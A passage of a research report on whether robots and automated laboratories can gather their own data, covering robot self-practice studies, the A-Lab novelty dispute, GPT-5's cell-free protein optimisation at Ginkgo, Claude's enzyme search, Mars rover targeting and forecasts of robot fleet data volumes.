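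### Better use of the robot's own attempts

Work at Google DeepMind gives more reason to doubt that finding, at least about the value of the data. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) started with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They trained it on robot demonstrations to predict both the next action and, as in RECAP, how many more steps the task needs. The robot then practised by reinforcement learning, and its reward at each step was the drop in the predicted number of steps left. The system also uses this prediction to detect success, counting a task as complete when the number is close to zero. They found this much more reliable than training the model to give a separate yes-or-no verdict. In one example, the prediction changed as soon as a part began to slip from the gripper, although the movement was barely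 visible, and on only one camera.

The policy at first succeeded 45 percent of the time on tasks from LanguageTable, in which a robot pushes blocks around a table. Autonomous practice that added 10 percent to the total robot time raised the success rate to 75 percent. Eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 percent.

This is nearly the opposite of what Mirchandani and colleagues found in 2024, but the methods differ. They trained their policies from scratch, usually to imitate successful attempts, and left large-scale pretraining for future work. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that pretraining was a key reason for their gains. The 2024 result therefore does not apply to every way of learning from a robot's own attempts.

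At DeepMind, one person still monitored several robots as they ran and ended an attempt if a station got into a bad state. Pushing blocks avoids much of the work of resetting the scene between attempts, because most arrangements of the blocks can serve as the next starting point.

*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) also reports that a policy trained on selected attempts by the system itself did as well as one trained on the same amount of expert demonstrations. The attempts came from a language-model agent working with a policy, so they were probably more skilled than that policy's attempts would have been alone. However, these tests ran in simulation, where resets need no human work.

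### Setting up each task once

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates resets and success detection on real robots. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, build both for each task with human feedback. People supply a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and the agents write a program to tell them apart. For threading a zip tie, the program checks two camera views to see whether the strap has passed through the head. As a safeguard, an attempt ends if the robot exceeds set limits on its movement. Once this setup is in place, the agents improve the policy without human help.

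Eight two-armed robot stations working in parallel learned to insert pins into holes 4 millimetres wide with near-perfect success in about 40 minutes, while a single station took over an hour and a half. The system also reached 100 percent success sooner than a leading method that relies on human corrections.

The headline success rate of 99 percent needs some care, because it allows eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44 percent of the time on each would reach it:

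1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ ≈ 0.99.

Xiao and colleagues deliberately count retries because a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes. But the figure doesn't measure how often the robot succeeds on the first try. Real conditions also made the research harder for the coding agents. All three agents the researchers tested learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

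ENPIRE requires human work for each task rather than each attempt. This saves a lot of work for a factory that needs one skill, but less for a general dataset. AutoRT's robots attempted over 6,650 different instructions, and giving one hour of human feedback on each would take a full-time worker more than three years. Most of ENPIRE's tasks also use rigid objects that a program can put back, the kind of task Mirchandani and colleagues thought realistic for autonomous collection. The resets for precise tasks start the robot just before the hardest part, so the data contain less of the movement leading up to it.

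Other recent systems still need human help when automation fails. *Recova* (2026) describes a system that recovers from many failures by itself but requests a new human demonstration after it has had to intervene twice in a row on the same task. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's October 2026 monograph, which still cites the 2024 study, concludes that autonomous collection moves some labour from steering robots to preparing scenes, checking results and controlling risk, and that no ratio of people to robots fits every case.

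Tests of how long a robot can run without help are usually too short to show that it rarely needs help. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) reports that a robot plugged in and unplugged a computer's graphics card for an hour without human assistance, but a robot that needed help as often as Scanford would also have about an even chance of getting through an hour unaided. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes a standard test that counts every time a person helps during a continuous run, but a typical run also lasts one hour. An arm making one attempt a minute would have to run for about 100 days without a failed reset to show with 95 percent confidence that resets fail no more than once in 48,000 attempts.

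## Can AI systems choose and carry out their own measurements in laboratories and remote places?

Laboratory robots avoid much of the reset problem because they can discard a used sample and start with a fresh one. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales published results from Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast made certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Adam proposed candidate genes, picked strains that each lacked one of them, and measured how the strains grew with different nutrients. King's group confirmed the conclusions with manual experiments. A technician still had to bring supplies and take away waste.

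### Choosing the most informative test

Time and materials limit how many tests a laboratory can run, so software needs a way to compare tests before running them. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed using information theory for this, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. The resulting measure, expected information gain, is now in wide use, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026):

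EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, d)].

Here θ is the unknown fact, d is the design of the experiment, and y is its result. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals log₂ N for N equally likely possibilities. H(θ) is the uncertainty before the experiment, and H(θ | y, d) is the uncertainty that remains after running design d and seeing result y. Because the result isn't known in advance, E is the average over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

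Suppose one of 16 laboratory bottles is contaminated, and a drop from it stops any reaction. If each bottle is equally likely to be the contaminated one, the uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Test A adds a drop from each of eight bottles to a reaction that normally works. Whether or not the reaction fails, eight candidates remain, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Test B adds drops from only two bottles. The reaction then has a 1/8 chance of failing, which would leave two candidates, and a 7/8 chance of working, which would leave 14.

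EIG(A) = 4 − 3 = 1 bit

EIG(B) = 4 − (1/8 × log₂ 2 + 7/8 × log₂ 14) ≈ 0.54 bits

Test B could immediately narrow the search to two bottles, but it will probably eliminate only two. If Test A gave the wrong result one time in ten, its expected gain would fall to 0.53 bits, slightly less than that of a perfectly reliable Test B.

Automated laboratories usually run many tests at once, and *CO-BED* (2023) describes how software can choose a whole batch together. In the bottle example, one can number the bottles from 0 to 15 in binary and run four reactions, one for each digit. Each reaction gets a drop from every bottle whose number has a 1 in that position. The pattern of failures gives the bad bottle's number, so the four tests supply all 4 bits, while running Test A four times would supply only 1.

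*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that expected information gain is the same quantity as the mutual information between θ and y, which set the ceiling on learning from records earlier in this report. One can therefore also write it as

EIG(d) = H(y | d) − E[H(y | θ, d)].

The first term is the uncertainty about the result, and the second is the part that would remain even if one knew θ. If a broken thermometer displays random numbers, its readings are very hard to predict, but knowing the true temperature would not help, so the expected gain from reading it is zero.

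The calculation needs a list of possible answers and a model of how likely each result is under each answer. If the fault lay in the tubes instead of the bottles, all four reactions would fail, and the software would incorrectly identify bottle 15 as the cause.

### The A-Lab's new materials

Misreading a result was the central issue in a dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab tried to make crystals that earlier calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind had predicted to be stable. Software that had learned from published recipes suggested which powders to combine, and robots mixed and heated them. Other software interpreted X-ray measurements of the product and used the results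 to plan further attempts. The original abstract, which is still on the listing site QxMD, claims 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

The X-ray measurements work because atoms in a crystal form regular planes. Planes a distance s apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at an angle φ that satisfies

λ = 2s sin φ.

For X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres and planes 0.3 nanometres apart, φ is about 15 degrees. A crystal has many sets of planes, so it produces a pattern of peaks at different angles. Software can compare this pattern with those expected from known and predicted crystals.

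Two different crystals can have very similar X-ray diffraction patterns. Suppose a predicted crystal has iron and chromium atoms in alternating positions, while a known material has the same atoms distributed randomly over those positions. The spacing is nearly the same, so the main peaks coincide. The ordered crystal should have a few extra peaks, but these are faint because iron and chromium scatter X-rays almost equally.

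In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London published an analysis of all the reported products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the supposedly new ordered crystals were probably known disordered ones, and that automated analysis of powder diffraction patterns was not yet reliable.

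Szymanski and colleagues responded in an *Author Correction*, which a listing by Raw Data Library dates to 2026. They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. X-ray data alone were inconclusive for the other four. They also removed a compound from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake. They said that "novel" had meant materials the A-Lab's own software had not encountered before, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected title ends in "inorganic materials".

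The correction lowers the success rate for the 58 targets from 71 percent to 62 percent, which is still high for compounds that the software had no recipe for. It also withdraws the suggestion that the A-Lab had found 41 substances unknown to chemists. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, but the original team produced it, and people had to read the patterns by hand to establish what the robots had made.

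### From hypothesis to result at Ginkgo

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a product that is much easier to identify, a protein that glows green. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process uses the contents of broken-open bacteria, rather than living cells, to make a protein from a DNA template. Many ingredients affect the yield, and their interactions are hard to predict.

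The experiments used plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus controls and samples with a known amount of protein. The machines handled most of the routine work, but people were involved at every stage.

| Stage | What software and machines did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Nothing | Chose the protein and the goal of a lower cost per gram |
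| Design | GPT-5 specified the mixtures | Listed the ingredients and the volumes it could use |
| Check | A program rejected designs that the machines could not run | Wrote the rules for the program |
| Preparation | Nothing | Made the bacterial extract, arranged the DNA supply, prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines |
| Experiment | Machines dispensed the liquids, kept most plates warm for about 20 hours and measured their glow | Wrote the machines' protocols and fixed problems with dispensing |
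| Analysis | Software converted the glow into grams of protein, and GPT-5 interpreted the results | Checked GPT-5's conclusions and bought ingredients it had suggested |

The experiments ran in six rounds over six months.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
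| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, a paper on the best earlier recipe, more detailed data, and better DNA and extract |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by how well GPT-5's reasoning met experts' criteria |

The six rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, although Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, which apparently include runs outside those rounds.

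GPT-5 chose mixtures by reasoning in text about earlier results, and Smith and colleagues do not report calculating expected information gain. They had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, partly because some failed the check. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when the designs had no scores.

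The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39. GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the cost reduction. The extract and the DNA account for most of the cost, and every reaction followed a standard protocol that used less of both than the earlier recipe. On the paper's figures, a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280 instead of $1,676. Roughly $330 of this saving came from using less extract and DNA, and only about $65 came from the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary. With the old amounts of extract and DNA, the same yield would have cost about $530 per gram, 24 percent less than the earlier recipe.

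It is also hard to tell how much of the higher yield was due to GPT-5. Staff improved the extract and the DNA before round 4, just as GPT-5 got its new tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the published figure instead of running the older recipe with the new extract and DNA, which would have shown how much GPT-5's mixtures contributed. Better evidence of GPT-5's skill is that, before it received the paper, it had suggested several cheap ingredients, including ribose, that Olsen and colleagues had found critical to lowering costs.

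### What the plates could and couldn't reveal

In round 1, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40 percent. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others that formed solid particles, and typical variation fell to 17 percent. Averaging four copies reduces this to about 8.5 percent. Even so, if 7,000 mixtures were all equally good, chance alone would make the highest-scoring one appear about 30 percent better than it was. The researchers therefore retested promising mixtures before naming the best.

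People did the final tests by hand in small tubes, where the reactions got more oxygen than in the robots' plates. The $422 mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but 0.29 in a plate. Another mixture yielded as much in tubes, and its plate yield of 0.72 was about three times the estimate for the earlier recipe. A search that relied only on the plates could have missed the cheapest mixture, because different recipes worked better in each kind of container.

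Some of GPT-5's conclusions also need more controlled experiments. In round 6, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures would contain spermidine, and these may have been better in other ways. Adding it to half of a set of otherwise identical wells would show whether it caused the higher yield. Smith and colleagues consider spermidine a plausible explanation but want more tests.

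Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well, so nothing glowed.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has demonstrated the result with only one protein and one type of extract. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a different test detected nine. OpenAI also says that people had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients.

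GPT-5 received the results as text to reason about, and Smith and colleagues do not report retraining it on them. But they consider nearly 150,000 data points in six months enough for reinforcement learning. If so, automated laboratories could supply training data as well as answers to particular questions, though the data from this laboratory would mostly concern a single protein.

### Designing proteins and reading instruments

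Anthropic has tested how much of such a project a language model can do before laboratory work begins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes the company's work on binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic gave two Claude models a long prompt, internet access, software tools and up to 12,500 hours of processor time over two days, or about 260 chips running continuously. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. Anthropic says some of the designs beat those of human experts.

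A binder that a program scores highly may still fail to bind, so someone has to make and test it. Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company that published a case study of the work, expects future systems to combine a general model that plans, specialised models that design molecules, and automated laboratories that measure them. The company would benefit from demand for such laboratories, but the A-Lab's difficulties support its view that AI systems will need more than a static dataset.

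Software is also taking over more of the interpretation. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Opus 5 received raw files from instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. It finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4 percent, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33. The purity figures nearly match, but these were routine measurements that the laboratory could already interpret.

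### An enzyme in other people's data

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* stated that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that normally copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene lies beside a long series of repeated DNA sequences. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that researchers adapted for gene editing.

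*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a search through 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed the tandem repeats in the DNA around a candidate gene. The system of enzyme and repeats occurs mainly in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

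Other people had gathered most of the data. The DNA sequences came from samples of seawater, soil and other habitats that researchers had collected and sequenced for their own purposes. The first sign that the repeats were active came from a 2022 experiment in which a different group recorded the RNA in bacteria during an infection. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that this group had not studied the system. Anthropic then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which also produced short RNA molecules from them. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

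Claude found the repeats in data that humans had already recorded, so it did not need an instrument or a robot. The agents could examine far more of this data than a person could. Anthropic's scientists do not know what the system does and have not shown that the enzyme is active. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 study had already described such an enzyme in a jumbo phage, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that encodes no protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats there and connect them with the enzyme and a third gene.

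Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even this. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, he says that his group had studied the same systems for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier. The group had analysed the same 2022 RNA data. It had not yet published its work, but it had used Claude extensively and given it drafts and key findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many in the field knew about these systems.

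Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on his conversations, though he says he can't be sure. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. It also says it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude worked from the DNA itself. In the session records, Claude examined the sequence and remarked on the repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that Claude recalled the answer, but something in its training could still have made the right candidate look more interesting. In 2023, a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent covering the enzymes. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so Claude might have learned about the enzymes without seeing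 anyone's conversations.

An independent group could repeat the search with a model that Anthropic trained before Mestre uploaded his work. If that model found the repeats, his conversations could not be the explanation. A failure would be inconclusive, because the older model might just be less capable. Either way, Mestre's group appears to have found the system first, so some researchers who study these enzymes already knew about it, although it had not been published.

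### Choosing rocks on Mars

On Mars, software has chosen what to measure. NASA's Perseverance rover normally receives commands once per Martian day. After it drives to a new spot, people on Earth need to see pictures before they can choose a rock to measure, and then they have to send their choice with the next set of commands. In the meantime, a program called AEGIS can choose a rock.

*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The rover's navigation cameras take a stereo picture, and the program looks for edges that join into closed outlines, which are probably rocks. It measures properties such as each rock's size, brightness, shape and distance, removes unsuitable rocks and ranks the rest by criteria set by the science team. It also excludes any target that would require pointing the instrument too close to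 the Sun or firing the laser at the rover. The laser then turns a tiny area of the chosen rock into glowing plasma. Each chemical element glows at particular wavelengths, so a spectrometer can identify the elements in the rock. These measurements pass the reach limit and, because nobody can see a rock's chemical composition, the sense limit too.

NASA JPL says it first tried AEGIS in 2010, to aim a camera on the rover Opportunity, and has used it on Curiosity since 2016. Before that, Curiosity sometimes fired its laser at a fixed angle after a drive and hit soil about half the time, according to the AEGIS team, quoted in Solar Daily. At first, scientists still selected most of Curiosity's targets, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own*. On Perseverance, AEGIS had chosen 170 targets by September 2024. During one drive of 2.44 kilometres over 83 Martian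 days, it chose 56 of the 112 rocks and soils that the laser measured, and the science team chose the others.

AEGIS's default settings favour pale bedrock. Where there is none, it usually picks a loose rock, but it sometimes mistakes a pale patch of soil for one. Once, the Sun was in the picture and the program found no usable target, so the team chose a different camera direction for later drives.

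### Instruments that decide when to look

AEGIS ranks rocks by their appearance and does not estimate how much information measuring each one would add. After fifty similar measurements of pale bedrock, measuring a dull grey stone might be expected to add more information, but AEGIS would still rank the pale rock higher until the team changed its settings.

Many other remote instruments choose even less. Several thousand Argo floats drift in the world's oceans. Every ten days, most of them dive to about 2,000 metres and measure temperature and salinity on the way up. They reach water that people rarely visit, but they mainly follow a schedule. Some underwater vehicles can instead follow what they detect. In 2018, researchers from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute and the University of Hawaii used one to track a layer of microscopic algae far below the surface. The vehicle adjusted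 its depth to stay where its sensor detected the most chlorophyll, although people had chosen the layer as its target beforehand.

Software sometimes has to choose a telescope's target because a person would be too slow. NASA launched its Swift satellite in 2004 to detect bursts of gamma rays, which human eyes can't see and which may last only seconds. When the satellite's wide-angle detector registered a burst, software used thresholds that astronomers had set to decide whether to point the other telescopes at it. The satellite could turn to face the burst within about a minute.

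In industrial inspection, an operator can guide a legged robot such as Boston Dynamics' Spot around a factory once, and the robot can then repeat the route at night. A thermal camera can detect an overheating bearing, and an ultrasonic microphone can pick up the sound of a gas leak that is too high-pitched for people to hear. The robot can take measurements when people aren't there and detect things they can't sense, but people decide which machines it should check and what counts as too hot.

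### Deciding what is worth measuring

In all these systems, people set the menu, though they leave different choices to the software.

| System | What people decided | What software chose |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Which properties make a rock a good target | Which rock to measure |
| A-Lab | To make a set of predicted compounds | Which recipes to try |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | The protein, the cost target and the ingredients | Which mixtures to test |
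| Claude's enzyme search | The family of enzymes and the databases | Which sequences were worth reporting |

Expected information gain can't determine which questions to investigate, because someone has to choose the unknown quantity θ before calculating the gain. Suppose a rover could map 1,000 pebbles in a square ten metres wide, locating each to the nearest centimetre. Each pebble has a million possible positions, so the map could supply about 20 bits per pebble, or 20,000 in all. Whether the rock beneath them formed in water is a yes-or-no question, so answering it would supply at most 1 bit. Geologists would much prefer to know how the rock formed, but the formula doesn't account for that preference.

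A language model can make some of these judgements because it has learned from a great deal of writing by scientists about what interests them. GPT-5 judged its list of ingredients too limited and proposed more than 20 others, and people bought those they could find. Many of the proposed ingredients were enzymes that no supplier sold, so the laboratory never tested them.

Claude had more freedom to decide what was interesting. Yoon and colleagues point out that conventional searches sort sequences by predefined features, so they miss unusual features that nobody thought to include. The repeats were one such feature, and Claude reported them without being told to look for them. However, the search covered only existing data, and when the next step required a new measurement, Anthropic's scientists made it in their own laboratory.

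## How soon could robots and automated instruments supply much of what AI systems learn from?

If 10,000 robots each recorded for 10 hours a day, in one year they would produce

10,000 robots × 10 hours × 365 days = 36.5 million hours of data.

Micro1, a California company that pays people to film their household chores, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026). That is about 1.9 million hours a year, so the robots would produce about 19 times as much.

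Epoch AI counts a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, so one camera on each robot would supply about 3.9 trillion tokens a year. The largest text datasets known in 2024 had up to 15 trillion tokens, so the fleet could match them in about four years, and a fleet ten times as large could do it in under five months. Robots could therefore soon supply a large share of training data by volume, but much of that data would be of little use.

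### How much of the data would be new

The company Peng reported on could use only 10 to 20 percent of the million hours of first-person video of people it had bought. The usable share may differ for robot data, but at the same rate the fleet would supply 3.7 to 7.3 million useful hours a year. Micro1's total would shrink too. Ravi Rajalingam, who runs a competing firm called Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the video his contractors submit is usable. If that were also true of Micro1's video, the robots would supply roughly four to eight times as much usable data as Micro1, not 19 times. However, Rajalingam may have meant only that half the video met his standards, not that it would improve a robot.

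Counting places instead of hours also shrinks the robots' lead. Micro1's roughly 4,000 contributors film in different households across 71 countries. Ten thousand robots in separate homes would cover only two and a half times as many households, and robots in a chain of identical warehouses might cover fewer settings than Micro1 does now.

Repetition is still useful for learning about rare events. A robot that repeats a 30-second task for 10 hours a day completes it 1,200 times daily, so 10,000 robots complete it 12 million times. If a box tears open once in 100,000 attempts, the fleet would record about 120 torn boxes a day, more than a person might see in a career.

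Each additional hour of data improves a robot's ordinary skills less than the one before. *EgoScale*, a project from Nvidia, trained a robot model on over 20,000 hours of first-person human video and found a log-linear relationship between the amount of data and the model's prediction error, meaning that every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount. Going from Micro1's 1.9 million hours to the fleet's 36.5 million is a 19-fold increase, or a little more than four doublings. If the relationship held at this scale, that increase would reduce the error only as much as going from about 1,050 hours to 20,000. The relationship can't hold indefinitely, because the error can't fall below zero.

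### Machines shipped and machines at work

| Machines | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In operation in 2025 |
| Consumer service robots | almost 34.2 million | Sales in 2025 |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | Sales in 2025 |
| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | Sales in 2025 |
| Humanoids, by IDC's count | nearly 25,000 | Shipments, January to June 2026 |
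| Humanoids, by Counterpoint's count | over 38,000 | Shipments, January to September 2026 |

Five million industrial robots operate in factories worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). If each recorded for 10 hours a day, they would produce about 18 billion hours of recordings a year. Most would show the same few movements, and as Goldberg points out, the robots' owners save little of the data.

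The other 2025 figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half of the professional robots move goods. The federation surveyed 238 suppliers and did not scale up their answers to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher. Its humanoid figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres that are meant for commercial work, not research or entertainment. The federation says most uses of these humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation.

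The 2026 figures come from two market research firms that evidently count differently. 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* reports IDC's total of nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's total of over 38,000 for the first three quarters, including over 16,000 in the third, which implies about 22,000 for the first half.

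A shipped robot may work only under supervision or hardly at all. Few humanoids yet seem to do manual work unattended, judging by Counterpoint's description of the buyers in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. The market leader, AgiBot, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree, in second place, sells mainly for research, education and entertainment. Counterpoint says humanoids in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects faster growth there in the first half of 2027.

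A robot guide at a theme park may record a great deal about how visitors behave but little about handling objects. Shops may be a better source of handling data. Galbot, a Chinese company with about 5 percent of the market, runs unstaffed kiosks and uses robots in the daily operation of pharmacies. It uses data from real sales to improve its model.

### Forecasts about robot skill

Arian Sadeghi, Micro1's vice president of robotics data, told Yang in April 2026 that robots will probably need "billions of hours" of video to learn household chores. He gave no calculation, and his company sells the video. Goldberg's 100,000-year gap equals about 880 million hours, which is not far from Sadeghi's estimate, but Goldberg based his figure on the size of language datasets rather than on how robots learn. At its current rate, Micro1 would need about 520 years to collect one billion hours.

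Robots could get there much sooner if sales grow as IDC expects. It forecasts shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030. If all of those recorded for 10 hours a day, they would produce

750,000 robots × 3,650 hours ≈ 2.7 billion hours a year.

So robots might supply billions of hours a year in the early 2030s, if every robot has enough useful work to fill 10 hours and competing companies pool their data. A company with AgiBot's current 29 percent share would get about 800 million hours from its own robots, of which perhaps 80 to 160 million would be useful. IDC's forecast also covers sales, not how skilled the robots will be, and IDC recently raised it by about half, which shows how uncertain it is.

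The largest investment in robot data so far is in video of people. Figure has committed a billion dollars to its Index project, which will collect 16 million videos from around the world, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars*. That is about $60 per video if all the money is spent on collecting them. Robots can learn what people do from such videos, but people still have to be present when they are recorded.

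Antioch, a New York start-up that raised $32 million in 2026, relies on simulation instead. Its co-founder Harry Mellsop considers Figure's approach sound but too expensive for most companies. He proposes doing most of the training in a simulator and using a smaller amount of real data to correct the simulator's errors. Amazon's Ring has found that Antioch's simulations match real results, even in situations set aside for testing. But Ring mostly makes doorbells and security cameras, so its experience is weak evidence about robots that handle objects.

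Zhang Heng of Motphys expects real robots' share of the data to shrink. He gave Peng similar reasons, saying that collecting data with real robots is slow and expensive, and that a varied dataset doesn't need to be so large. Both men sell simulation software. If they are right, robots could become skilled without supplying most of their own training data. But their approach depends on real measurements wherever the physics is uncertain, as with wet glasses and cloth.

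Some roboticists expect much slower progress. Based on his argument about touch, Brooks predicted in 2025 that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry and has little reason to play down its prospects, also cites high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case.

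Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI* reports that humanoid robots succeed nearly 100 percent of the time in controlled settings such as factories, but only 70 to 80 percent of the time at simple household tasks such as folding a T-shirt. These figures measure skill at particular tasks, and a robot that folds every shirt perfectly might still produce no data that would improve a model at anything else.

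### Forecasts about general models

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predicted more broadly that AI systems would soon move from learning from human data to learning from experience. Their reasons were that AI agents had begun to act in complex real environments and that reinforcement learning could now handle open-ended reasoning problems.

This prediction could come true without any robots. An agent that learns by writing and running programs is learning from experience, and it can make thousands of attempts in the time a robot takes to fold a shirt. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this version of the prediction, but they are not evidence that data from the physical world will soon replace human records.

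Bernt Børnich, the founder of the humanoid robot company 1X, argues that intelligence will scale with robots acting in the world. His reasoning resembles Goldberg's data flywheel. 1X sells a humanoid for the home, so it would benefit if customers and investors believed him.

The claim is plausible for robot skill, within the limits *EgoScale* suggests. If each doubling of the data brings the same improvement, a company must keep doubling its fleet to improve at a steady rate, unless it sends the new robots to places unlike those it already covers.

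There is much less evidence that robots' data would make a general model more intelligent. Data from the library robot Scanford improved a general model's reading, but nobody tested whether the model got better at anything else. To test Børnich's claim, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with a lot of robot data and one without, and compare them on problems that no robot had practised, such as predicting the outcome of an unfamiliar physics experiment. If intelligence scales as he says, the difference should grow with the number of robots.

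### Laboratories and scientific discovery

Nobody appears to publish a census of automated laboratories. The Acceleration Consortium at the University of Toronto has over 30 partner laboratories that use software to choose experiments and machines to run them, according to *LAP* (2026), which proposes a standard way for AI agents to operate instruments. The US National Science Foundation has announced $380 million for 20 teams to set up a network of new automated laboratories. *U Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven 'Cloud Laboratories'* (2026) announced in July that the University of Utah team will get $20 million over four years. The network's laboratories are still being set up, so they will produce little data for now.

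Existing automated laboratories also need people. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China* describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents coordinate more than 20 kinds of instrument to make and read DNA. A researcher may only have to state the goal, but staff still load the chemicals, maintain the equipment and supervise. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that such laboratories now run around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Their ability to recover from faults is still immature, according to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026).

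Each laboratory can also do only a narrow range of work. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Building Labs* that existing laboratories run only the procedures their builders planned for, and that a new kind of experiment requires extensive manual engineering. The A-Lab's software, for example, manages 28 devices of 16 types, and *LAP* reports that each needed its own hand-written connection.

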